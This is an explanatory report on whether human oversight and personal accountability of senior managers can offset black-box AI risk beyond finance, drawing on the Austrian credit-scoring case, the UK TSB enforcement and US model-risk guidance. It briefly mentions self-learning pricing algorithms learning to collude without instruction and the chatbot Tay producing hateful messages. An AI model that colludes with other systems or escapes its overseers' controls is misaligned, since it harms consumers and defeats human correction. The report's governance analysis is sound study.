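# Can Human-in-the-Loop Governance Address Black-Box AI Risk Beyond Finance?

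## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Human-in-the-loop governance means controlling an AI system by involving people in its decisions or holding them accountable for the results. Regulators often turn to it when the system is a black box, meaning that its users, and often its makers, cannot trace how it gets from input to output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have studied human oversight of automatic machinery in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production for decades, but that the scale and opacity of current AI systems raise new difficulties.

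A dispute in Austria illustrates the decisions at issue. A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm, had rated her credit standing as too low. When she asked the firm for her score, it sent her one that indicated excellent creditworthiness, according to Langenbucher and Bauer in *Explaining Credit Scores*. She went to the data protection authority and then to the courts for an explanation of the score that the operator must have received. Dun & Bradstreet refused to say more, citing trade secrecy.

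Regulators commonly call the organisation that makes an AI system its provider and the organisation that uses it its deployer. These terms fit the Austrian case only loosely, because Dun & Bradstreet ran the scoring itself and the operator acted on the resulting score, probably by comparing it with a fixed threshold. An employee of the operator who saw only that score could not have explained the refusal.

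Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that regulators should make senior people personally responsible for their firm's AI, so that nobody can use the black box as a defence. They add that the approach has great potential in "any other regulated industry" with the same problem. This report tests the broader claim that accountable people can make up for a system's opacity in hospitals, insurance, law, drug manufacturing and driving as well as in banks.

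Almost every business obeys some regulations, so "regulated" has a narrower meaning in this claim. An industry is regulated when firms or professionals need a licence to work in it, a supervisor can inspect them and demand information, the supervisor or a court can impose sanctions, and the licence holders owe duties to clients or the public. Finance has all of these elements. Senior staff must pass a fit-and-proper test, which checks their reputation and experience; penalties range from fines to disqualification from office; and conduct rules require staff to treat customers fairly. Other industries may divide these elements among several parties. In medicine, for instance, the doctor holds a licence to practise, while a different authority clears the device that the doctor uses. The Austrian customer relied instead on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection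 law, which covers organisations in every trade and does not license them.

### Why a system can be opaque

In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity, and many later writers start from her categories. The first arises when companies and states deliberately keep a system secret. The second arises when a system is open to inspection but the people who use it lack the training to read it. The third comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works.

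Secrecy explains most of the Austrian case. A court-appointed expert could list what Dun & Bradstreet would have to hand over: the personal data behind each variable, the value of each variable for this customer, and how the model turned those values into a score. This suggests that an outsider with access could have checked the result. Opacity caused by a lack of training, by contrast, depends on the reader. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses that opacity is tied to users as well as to systems. A model that its engineers understand may therefore still be a black box to the nurse who works with it.

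In machine learning, a training procedure produces the rule that connects input to output, rather than a person writing it. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs fit a large body of past examples. The model may contain millions of parameters, and a doctor who inspected them would learn nothing about why it flagged a particular patient. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes this as a cognitive mismatch, meaning that the process that produced the output does not translate into terms people can reason with. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even with full access to how a neural network learns, experts cannot say how it arrived at what it learned.

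Frequent updating makes matters worse. Developers retrain a model because it tends to lose accuracy when conditions no longer match its training data, as when a hospital changes its records software or a wealthier population moves into the district. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters a patient's details and receives a diagnosis, then enters identical details for another patient after an update and receives a different one. The doctor cannot tell whether the update fixed an error or introduced one. Two hospitals that retrain the same product on their own patients can also get different diagnoses for identical details on the same day. Updating complicates approval too. Buckley and colleagues observe that if a system keeps learning after deployment, the version in use is no longer the one the regulator authorised.

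The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a regulator can restore oversight by forcing disclosure when a firm conceals its system for commercial reasons. When there is too much material to review, triage helps only in part; the paper's example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which has more than 1,250 devices to oversee. Firms also have a motive to present concealment as complexity. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns that technical opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability, and that claims of it deserve scrutiny. A rule that removes the black box as a defence is most clearly useful against a firm that could explain its system but prefers not to. It is less clear what the rule achieves when no one can explain the system.

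### Why average accuracy does not settle a single case

One answer to opacity is validation, which means testing a system on many cases, before and during use, whether or not anyone understands how it works. The results are evidence of how well the system performs overall, but the user has to decide whether to rely on a particular output.

Suppose a diagnostic model assesses 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have an unusual condition. It could be right for 920 of the 950 ordinary patients and 30 of the 50 unusual ones. Its accuracy would then be 95 per cent overall, but about 97 per cent for ordinary patients and 60 per cent for unusual ones. A doctor who knows only the overall figure may not know which group's figure applies to the patient in the room. Even with the right figure, the doctor would not know whether the model was wrong about this patient.

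The difficulty is sharpest when a competent user disagrees with the system. Hatherley describes a specialist who favours one treatment while the model recommends another, and who cannot question the model as they would a colleague. Some philosophers reply that a user is justified in accepting the output of any demonstrably reliable system, so the specialist should go with whichever of the two has the better record. Hatherley objects that it is often hard to establish which record is better, and that the answer for the whole population may differ from the answer for a local community or for patients with a particular disease. Still, where a model clearly outperforms doctors on similar cases, deferring to it will lead to fewer mistakes, although a doctor who always defers will catch none of the mistakes the model makes.

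Explainability is how well someone can tell a given person how a system works in general or why it produced a particular output. Buckley and colleagues ask that an AI system's functions, limits and risks be explainable "to someone", who might be a senior manager, a regulator, a court or a customer. They also cite the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who distinguishes claims about a system, such as its developers' account of what it can do, from claims by a system about a specific case. A bank might satisfy its regulator about how a model works in general but have nothing useful to tell a customer whom the model turned down.

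Software can generate explanations of individual outputs, usually by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes. These explanations approximate the model's reasoning and may misdescribe it. Hatherley cites an experiment in which such tools produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. Scholars of medical AI disagree about how much explainability regulators should demand.

### Three arrangements with one name

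Writers apply the phrase "human in the loop" to arrangements that have little in common beyond the presence of a person.

Under case review, a person checks the AI output for a single case, such as a scan, a claim or a court filing, before that output takes effect. This is close to what lawmakers usually have in mind. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the phrase for anyone who takes part in a specific decision that an algorithm also helps to make. The definition doesn't require the person to be effective, because laws regularly put people into automated processes without ensuring that they can do the job. The reviewer's main power is the override, a decision to replace or reject the AI output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, makes reviewers less likely to use that power. Reviewers may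 also fail because they lack information, expertise, time or institutional support, according to FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies.

In live supervision, a system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in or stop it. Some writers call this person the human "on" the loop. Unlike in case review, where an unreviewed claim waits in a queue, the system carries on if the person does nothing. The supervisor therefore has to act in time, and Crootof and colleagues remark that people are no good at taking over a vehicle milliseconds before a crash. Gaube and colleagues add that a supervisor needs enough understanding to recognise trouble and enough control to act on it.

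Named-manager accountability is a rule that makes an identified senior person answerable to a regulator for an area of a firm's work, including its AI. After a breach in a British bank, for example, the regulator asks whether the responsible manager took reasonable steps, meaning what someone in that post could reasonably have done to prevent it. The manager may never see any of the AI's outputs. Buckley and colleagues nevertheless describe their proposal as putting the human in the loop, which uses the phrase much more broadly than Crootof and colleagues define it. The two groups' views differ less than their terms do, since Crootof and colleagues also think that lawmakers focus too much on the reviewer and too little on the people who design, buy and deploy the system.

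A firm can have any of these arrangements without the others. A hospital may require a radiologist to confirm every finding while no executive answers to a regulator for the software. A bank may name an executive responsible for a credit model that decides thousands of applications a day without anyone reading the files. A warehouse may give an operator a stop button for its robots but have no case review or named manager. Evidence that one arrangement works is therefore weak evidence for another, and readers learn little from a firm's statement that it "keeps a human in the loop" unless the firm explains who the human is and what that person can do.

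### Three questions for every industry

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a person in the loop might serve, including correcting errors, giving reasons, bearing liability, slowing a process down and preserving jobs. They complain that policymakers rarely say which purpose they intend. Three of the purposes relate directly to the claim about opacity, and each raises a question.

*Does a person catch the system's errors?* Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without human involvement, it accused people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the accusation. This was not an experiment, and the cases that reached a person may have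 differed from the rest. Taken at face value, the figures indicate that review removed about half of the errors but left a rate that no agency should accept.

*Does someone answer for the harm?* Answering for harm means owing compensation, facing a sanction or at least accounting for the failure to an authority. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a position that, in AIhub's summary, absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. If the person in that position had no authority to fix the system, making them liable punishes them without giving anyone who could improve the system a reason to do so.

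*Can the person affected get reasons and a correction?* In the Austrian case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the firm had used and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, because that would help her challenge the decision. Correction is a separate step, since a person may receive a clear explanation of a wrong decision and have no way to reverse it.

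Success on one question does not guarantee success on the others. The Austrian customer won a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, so the firm was held accountable, but she had to go back to court to get the explanation. Explanations may also do nothing to improve accuracy. Langenbucher and Bauer point out that a scoring firm with sole access to its model can select the explanations that make its decisions look best, and the customer would have trouble noticing. A diligent reviewer may correct most of a system's errors in a firm where nobody is held accountable for the rest.

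Under the standard of reasonable steps, the questions can have different answers. If a manager orders thorough validation and cuts a system's error rate from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, the regulator may well conclude that the manager did everything the post required. People in the remaining 2 per cent still receive wrong decisions, and the manager's good work is a reason for holding no individual responsible. Whether these people can get compensation or a fresh decision depends on other rules, such as the firm's liability and a right of appeal.

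## The proposal made for finance

Four scholars of financial law, Ross Buckley, Dirk Zetzsche, Douglas Arner and Brian Tang, developed the case for holding managers responsible for AI. They began with a working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, 2020), which described the black box problem as "rendering accountability impossible". Buckley and colleagues published a revised version in the *Sydney Law Review* in March 2021, and their 2023 book chapter keeps human responsibility central.

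The argument has four steps. Supervisors cannot see enough of a firm's AI to control it from outside. Licensing each algorithm would not solve this, because algorithms keep changing. The firm's own managers are better placed to control the AI, but they need a reason to make the effort. The law should therefore make particular managers answerable for it, so that fear of punishment drives them to find out what their systems do.

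### Why supervision from outside falls short

The first step rests on three features of AI in finance. Information asymmetry means that an algorithm's developers know its functions and limits far better than the bank that buys it or the bank's supervisor. Vendors also have commercial reasons not to explain their products fully. Data dependency means that a system may behave differently when its data change. Interdependency means that AI systems can react to one another with unexpected results. Trading algorithms acting within the same milliseconds have caused flash crashes (sudden, extreme price swings) that a supervisor might not have foreseen by examining each algorithm separately.

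Matthias Paul disputed part of this in a published reply to the working paper. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* that many hedge funds and trading firms build their own systems and that banks often use several providers at once, so they depend less on vendors than the argument assumes. He also doubts that the risks are new. Human advisers sold customers unsuitable products to earn commission, and traders manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate, long before algorithms could have been the cause. When a firm builds its own system, the gap between builder and user narrows, but the supervisor is still outside the firm. Whether the risks are new matters less, since the argument requires only that AI makes them harder to supervise.

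Buckley and colleagues argue against licensing each algorithm because developers amend their programs almost daily, and a firm that had to seek approval each time might find small improvements uneconomic. A self-learning system would also soon differ from the version that was licensed. Tests have limited value if the regulator's data differ from the data the system will process in use, and in 2021 Buckley and colleagues knew of no software that could monitor a self-learning AI's conduct.

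They also considered giving an algorithm legal personality and capital to pay for any harm it caused. The algorithm would stop operating when the money ran out. They rejected the idea because nobody can set the right amount without knowing what the algorithm might do wrong.

Punishing firms after the event is also difficult. A financial regulator usually has to prove negligence or ill intent, and it may fail if it cannot establish how the AI worked. Punishing the AI itself would be pointless, since fines and reputational damage do not deter software. Naming a responsible manager in advance lets the regulator investigate what that person did to understand and control the system. Emails, minutes and test reports may show this even if the algorithm remains obscure.

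The UK, Australia and Hong Kong already had regimes of this kind. Australian banks, for example, had to give their regulator a statement of each accountable person's responsibilities and a map showing how responsibility was divided across the bank. In June 2020 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body for securities regulators, suggested that regulators consider requiring firms to designate senior managers to oversee the development, testing and use of AI. The proposal for finance would write AI explicitly into such regimes and add specific duties.

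### Three tools and an off switch

The first duty is AI due diligence, which the firm must complete before it buys, adopts or deploys a system. The responsible manager would have to ensure that the firm takes full stock of the system's characteristics, which includes mapping its data sets and analysing their biases, gaps and quality. Buckley and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that judges creditworthiness by how consistently people use their phones. It may discriminate against members of religions who tend not to use them one day a week. A data map would show that the model relied on phone records, and a careful manager could then ask whose records would look irregular.

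The proposal does not specify when a system would fail this inspection. Paul points out that a self-learning system may find new data after its launch, and that large data sets commonly have gaps. He asks whether a known gap should stop the launch or whether the firm need only be aware of it. He adds that financial firms already audit their technology suppliers regularly, so the duty may change less than it appears to.

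An explainability standard would then apply for as long as the system is in use. The manager would have to document the AI's functions, limits and risks and be able to explain them, and the supervisor would check that the manager had done so. The check should show whether anyone at the firm understands the system well enough to notice when it goes beyond its limits.

The two versions of the proposal differ on how much detail an explanation needs. As Paul quotes it, the working paper required enough detail to allow "remanufacturing of the code". He objects that even conventional banking software, with its millions of lines of code, might fail this test, and that a strict standard could end many applications. He thinks firms could explain their systems at a higher, functional level, but doubts whether this weaker requirement would contain the risk. The 2021 article drops the remanufacturing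 test and would let the standard vary with the system's risk, its impact and the person who needs the explanation.

The third tool is an independent AI review committee of experts from several disciplines. They should be able to spot problems that the manager lacks the knowledge to see and the developers do not want to raise. In the phone example, someone familiar with religious practice might recognise the pattern at once. Buckley and colleagues want financial regulators to create these committees, although their examples are bodies that companies set up for themselves. Axon, which makes body cameras for police, accepted its ethics board's recommendation not to use facial recognition in them for the time being. Google disbanded one of its review boards after disagreements, according to a newspaper report cited in the paper. A committee would only advise, and management and the board would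 remain responsible.

The off switch is for systems that escape these controls. The paper's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public and was producing anti-Semitic and misogynistic messages within 16 hours. The proposal would require an off switch where the system's risk and impact justify one, and a plan for carrying on without the AI.

Paul shows why that plan matters. If fraudsters fed misleading data to a card company's fraud detector, the company could turn it off and keep processing payments. But turning off a system that trades securities might lose orders and cause further damage. Someone also has to notice that a system needs to be turned off. Anyone who read Tay's messages could see that it had gone wrong, but if a credit model wrongly rejects one applicant in twenty, those rejections look like all the others.

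### Five difficulties

Buckley and colleagues raise five difficulties with their own proposal. The most basic is that managers may be no more able to control AI than supervisors are, especially if the managers take no part in coding or data collection. Buckley and colleagues reply that managers can demand internal reports, set limits on risk, control the budgets for code and data, and adjust staff pay, and that personal responsibility would give them a strong incentive to use and improve these powers. If managers still failed to control the AI, they and the board would remain responsible for any harm. The argument about managers' powers has some merit, because a manager can refuse to buy a system or can fund more testing before its launch, while a supervisor usually cannot. But the reply also accepts that the AI may stay out of control, and for that case it establishes only who would be responsible.

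Managers may also be unwilling to curb AI that makes money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, senior bankers struggled to understand the risks of complex structured products but had little incentive to stop selling them, because the profits raised their pay and improved their reputations. The paper acknowledges that its proposal leaves the profit motive in place. Managers would, however, risk personal sanctions, and review committees would add further scrutiny. Whether this is enough will depend on how likely and how severe the sanctions are compared with the bonus a manager gives up.

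The reply is weakest on collusion. Self-learning systems at different firms may learn to cooperate on prices, without being told to, because it is more profitable than competing. The World Economic Forum suggested restricting what such systems can communicate, requiring valid business reasons for their decisions, and having people oversee the systems. Buckley and colleagues doubt that these measures will always be enough, and turn again to personal responsibility. But each manager sees only their own firm's part of the market, and its prices may look reasonable by themselves. A competition authority that can collect data from several firms has a better chance of detecting the pattern.

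A fourth worry is that the rules may deter good managers from taking jobs that involve AI, which could slow innovation or leave those jobs to less thoughtful people. The authors recommend that regulators reward good conduct as well as punish bad conduct, offer continuing education and let start-ups combine the expertise of several executives. They also recommend some collective duties, because managers who answer only for their own areas may stop watching their colleagues' areas. To illustrate what is at stake, they cite Westpac, an Australian bank that paid a penalty of A$1.3 billion after its payments software was involved in 23 million breaches of financial crime laws.

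The last difficulty is deference to technologists. The authors had seen senior finance professionals, some at major Australian banks, accept assurances from AI developers that they would not have accepted from other suppliers. They call for a change of culture and recommend seven questions that Spiegelhalter wrote for anyone buying or using an AI system. The questions include whether the system works in new real-world settings, whether something simpler would do as well, and whether the system recognises when its answers are uncertain.

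This observation raises a problem for the incentive argument. Australia's accountability regime had applied to large banks since July 2018, so some of these people may already have been subject to possible personal sanctions when they deferred to developers. The paper gives no date for the observation, which may have been made before then. It also offers no evidence that managers in any of the existing regimes had begun to check technology more carefully.

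### Whether responsibility makes errors visible

The proposal does place responsibility on people with the power to act. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* criticizes firms for expecting human reviewers to take responsibility for decisions while executives and technologists keep the power. A senior manager who can cancel a contract or delay a launch has much more power than those reviewers.

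Fear of sanctions should help most when an error could be found but nobody has looked for it. In 2019 it emerged that Deutsche Bank's systems against financial crime had used two wrongly defined parameters since 2010, which may have let suspicious transactions escape detection. A manager worried about personal liability might well have ordered a check of those settings, and a competent check could have found the mistake. In a machine-learning model, the fault may lie in the combined effect of thousands of parameters, none of which is wrong by itself. Someone has to answer for that error too, but a manager cannot learn where it is from the threat of punishment.

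The explainability standard should fill this gap, but it partly assumes that the opacity can be removed. It can work well when the opacity comes from secrecy or a lack of training, because a manager can then demand disclosure or hire experts. If even the developers cannot say why the system reaches its results, the manager has to give up the system or settle for a general account of its functions and limits. Giving it up would amount to a ban on the most opaque systems. Such a ban may be sensible for some uses, but the authors do not defend one, and it fits poorly with their concern for innovation. A general account would not make errors in individual cases any easier to see.

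Explanation and responsibility may also conflict. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) claim in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that there is an "unavoidable trade-off" between attributing legal responsibility and the technical explainability of AI. They compare arrangements in which people only monitor an AI, take a single action at the end or interact with it closely. These people all work directly with the system, so the result does not automatically apply to an executive several levels above it. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a regulator can strengthen both responsibility and explainability simply by demanding them.

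A bank could also find errors through validation, for example by comparing the phone-based model's refusals across religious groups or testing its predictions against actual repayments. The bank is better placed than the regulator to do this because it can test the model on its own customers. A full stocktaking could include such tests, and several of Spiegelhalter's questions require them. But the proposal describes the duty to map data in much more detail than any duty to measure errors, and Spiegelhalter's questions are only a recommended checklist.

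It is also uncertain how strict the manager's responsibility would be. In a short statement of its argument, *Regulating AI in Finance*, by Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, says that managers will be responsible even if the AI does not perform as it should. It also calls due diligence and explainability "the keys to their personal defence". If diligence excuses managers, they can again use the black box as a defence, by arguing that they made every reasonable inquiry and that no inquiry would have revealed the fault. If it does not, careful people have more reason to refuse the job.

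A defence based on diligence can also reward paperwork over safety. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of failing seriously in a given year, and the regulator would sanction the manager after half of such failures, so the manager's risk of a sanction is 5 per cent. Testing that halves the chance of failure would cut this risk to 2.5 per cent. Paperwork that lowers the chance of a sanction after a failure from 50 to 10 per cent would cut the manager's risk to 1 per cent and leave customers no safer. A regulator can resist this by insisting on proof of testing, but it then needs enough expertise to judge the tests, and the argument's premise is that it lacks such expertise.

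The proposal does the least for customers. Buckley and colleagues would require managers to explain their AI's decisions "at least to their regulators", so a rejected borrower might still have to rely on other laws to get an explanation or a correction.

### What the argument needs from a sector

Zetzsche and colleagues suggest that the approach could work "potentially in any regulated industry". Neither they nor Buckley and colleagues test this claim sector by sector, and the 2021 article mentions medicine and criminal sentencing only in passing. It also describes finance as unique from an AI perspective. Finance has had standardised digital data since the 1970s, many of its tasks have clear goals and fixed rules, and it can pay for highly skilled staff. The article notes that a lack of well-structured data has held back AI in healthcare.

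Paul draws the opposite conclusion from AI's spread across industries. He compares AI to electricity, which has so many uses that no single set of rules could cover them all. He agrees that manager responsibility should play a part in software development in finance, but he prefers the approach of the EU's draft AI Act. The draft imposed heavier duties on uses that could do serious harm, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. His objection is strongest against a uniform standard of explainability. A rule about who is responsible can cover many different uses if the regulator adjusts what it expects of the manager in each.

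Before the argument can apply to another sector, that sector needs to have the following:

- Licensed firms. The supervisor must be able to set conditions for doing business, inspect records and restrict or withdraw permission. Otherwise it has no way to make a firm build the internal controls on which the proposal relies.
- Identifiable managers. At least one senior person must have real authority over the purchase, budget and use of the AI. Where several organisations share these decisions, a named manager may end up answering for choices that someone else made.
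- Credible sanctions. Managers must believe that the regulator will discover failures and punish them heavily enough to outweigh the profit from looking away.
- Power to demand information from vendors. A large bank can make disclosure a condition of the contract. A small buyer facing a dominant vendor may need the law to compel disclosure, and without it the manager cannot carry out due diligence or explain the system.
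- Power to switch the system off. The manager needs the authority and technical means to stop the AI, some way of learning that it has gone wrong, and a fallback that does less harm than leaving it on.

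## How personal accountability for AI works in banks

Since March 2016, Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) has held named managers accountable for what happens in their part of a bank. It now also covers insurers and most other financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, enforces the regime alongside the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers. Banks also practise model risk management, in which specialists test a model and limit its use. Managers who are accountable for an AI system have a reason to look for its errors, and model risk management helps them find those errors.

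### From appointment to sanction

A bank needs the regulator's approval before it can put someone in a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of risk. It also has to submit a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business that person will answer for. If something goes wrong later, the regulator can look up whose area it was.

None of these functions is specific to AI. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a company's guide for finance directors, describes this as the regulator's settled position. Responsibility for an AI system therefore depends on where the bank uses it and may fall on several people. If a model decides loan applications, the head of lending might answer for the decisions, the chief information officer for the technology and the chief risk officer for the testing. This overlap means that someone is always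 responsible, but it also lets each of them shift blame to the others.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a regulator can act against a manager if rules were breached in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. It can also act if the manager broke the conduct rules, which require reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control and in line with regulation. Where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies, managers must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

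A wrong output from an AI system does not by itself make a manager liable on either ground. Some people in the industry object that holding managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand is too burdensome. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), the FCA thinks it reasonable to expect managers in such posts to understand the AI. That leaves open how much they must understand when even the developers cannot trace the system's reasoning.

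If the regulator finds a failing, it can fine the manager or bar them from similar posts. Managers who settle early pay less.

### The TSB migration

The closest precedent for AI involves ordinary banking software. TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell then took over TSB and planned to move it to a new platform. TSB hired Sabadell's own technology subsidiaries, together called SABIS, to design, build and run the platform, and SABIS brought in further suppliers.

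Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) states that he was responsible for designing and managing the migration programme and for TSB's relationship with its supplier, SABIS. He knew SABIS well because he had been chief executive of its Spanish arm before he joined TSB.

TSB's original migration date was November 2017. Abarca was instrumental in postponing the move, and the bank's new plan put much more weight on testing. The programme soon fell behind this plan too, and TSB departed from some of its testing principles to keep to the new date. Meanwhile, it had launched a few services early on the new platform, and every launch ran into problems.

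On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready, but noted that some tests were incomplete. It also referred to confirmations from its critical suppliers, though it had not yet received all of them. The suppliers' statements contained caveats, and some described what the suppliers expected to do rather than what they had done. Abarca then gave TSB a written attestation. In a single paragraph, he asserted that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied the bank could rely on its letter. He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it.

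TSB moved its systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, and the problems affected all 550 branches. The PRA traced the technical problems mainly to configuration, capacity and coding. TSB took more than six months to restore normal service to some customers and paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. In December 2022 the two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

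In April 2023, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. According to a Bank of England news release, he did not ensure that TSB kept reassessing the supplier's ability and capacity or that it obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. He also did not think hard enough about whether to investigate further before he reassured the board. The PRA concluded that his conduct was outside the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position.

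None of these findings required the PRA to show that Abarca had written the faulty code or could have understood it. The PRA compared the supplier's letter with what he told the bank and asked what he had done to check the letter. Neither a good contract nor the supplier's membership of the same group was a defence. A regulator could examine a vendor's assurance that its credit model is accurate and fair in the same way. Buckley and colleagues had watched senior bankers accept this kind of assurance from AI developers, and the TSB case shows that doing so can cost a manager money.

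Abarca also had warnings, because the early launches had gone badly and customers who could not log in noticed at once. A credit model's manager may get no such signal when the model wrongly refuses applicants. The regime had been in force for two years when TSB migrated, so the prospect of personal liability did not prevent this failure, though it may have prevented others elsewhere.

Public information about enforcement is patchy. The law firm Macfarlanes reported that the FCA, answering a freedom of information request, said it had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people under the regime on 27 April 2022. Macfarlanes expected more fines within one to two years. However, an investigation may end without a sanction, and the figures are more than four years old. A current total would also be hard to interpret, because few sanctions could mean that managers behave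 well or that regulators rarely win. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare similar firms with and without the regime, or the same firms before and after it, and such evidence is scarce.

### Testing a model that nobody can fully explain

Banks have long relied on statistical models whose errors can be expensive, and their supervisors have developed ways to check these models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued joint guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, became a common reference for banks in other countries too.

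The bank starts with an inventory that records each model's purpose, owner, data and known limits. People who did not build the model then validate it. They check its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and data suit its purpose, and compare its outputs with what later happened. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it for declining performance. SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", meaning that reviewers need enough expertise to find faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

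Suppose a bank wants to use a neural network to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and nobody can explain why it rates one applicant at 3 per cent and another at 6. A validator can keep some past loans out of the training data and test the model on them. If the model gives 5,000 of these borrowers a 4 per cent chance of default, about 200 of them should have defaulted. If 320 did, the bank can tell that the model underestimates risk in that range, even without knowing why.

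The validator can repeat the comparison for different regions, ages and types of job. They can also run a simple, well-understood model alongside the network and study the applicants on whom the two disagree. Another check is to change one input at a time and see whether the estimate moves in an absurd direction, such as a higher income making default look more likely. If the results are mixed, the bank may restrict the network to small loans, or to the kinds of applicants it assessed well, and keep the old model ready as a replacement.

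Conceptual soundness is harder to establish for an opaque model. The validator can judge the choice of data and the training method but cannot follow how the model turns an application into a score, so the validator has to rely more on comparing predictions with actual outcomes. For loans, this comparison is incomplete, because a bank learns whether the people it accepted repaid but not whether the people it refused would have. Its tests are therefore much better at finding bad borrowers whom the model let through than good borrowers whom it turned away. The bank could lend to a small random sample of those it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, but this costs money, and the bank has less to gain from finding wrongful refusals than from finding bad loans.

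Validating a model also does not show why an applicant was refused. American lenders must send rejected applicants adverse action notices stating the main reasons. A bank that cannot identify those reasons because its model is opaque has a legal problem, even if the model predicts defaults accurately.

In Britain, the PRA's equivalent of SR 11-7 is supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in 2024. It asks banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk, so a named person is accountable if the validation team is weak. Addleshaw Goddard lists SS1/23 among the existing rules that UK regulators consider sufficient for AI. The United States has no direct counterpart to the SM&CR, so the content of its model guidance matters more.

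### What the United States changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with a new text, issued as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance still covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and vendor products. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

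The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies left both out because these technologies are new and changing fast, so banks have the least guidance on the systems that supervisors have the least experience with. The guidance would still cover the neural network that estimates defaults, but not a chatbot that answers questions about fees or an agent that makes payments.

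The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that failure to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism. One argument for this is that a small bank with a few simple models doesn't need controls as elaborate as a large bank's. The OCC had already had to clarify that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. But validators, whose job is to challenge models, may lose some influence inside their banks because they can no longer warn the owner of a profitable model that examiners will object if the bank skips a test.

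The agencies promised a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". Agencies use such requests to collect views before deciding whether to write rules. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it since. The FDIC has issued a different request, about its examinations of banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, that request mentions agentic AI but is mainly about how examiners should do their work. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the three agencies to reverse policy changes that she believes weaken their examiners.

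According to CNA's unnamed sources, the Federal Reserve and the OCC had begun asking banks, without waiting for new guidance, to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. They also asked about human oversight and "kill switches", which correspond to the off switch in the proposal for finance.

### Agents and the limits of case review

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that mainly covers the systems the April guidance leaves out. The OCC calls them "Super Intelligence", a term that federal agencies now use for AI under an October 2026 executive order. The framework does not bind banks, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework is still the fullest account so far of how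 an American supervisor thinks about people who oversee AI agents.

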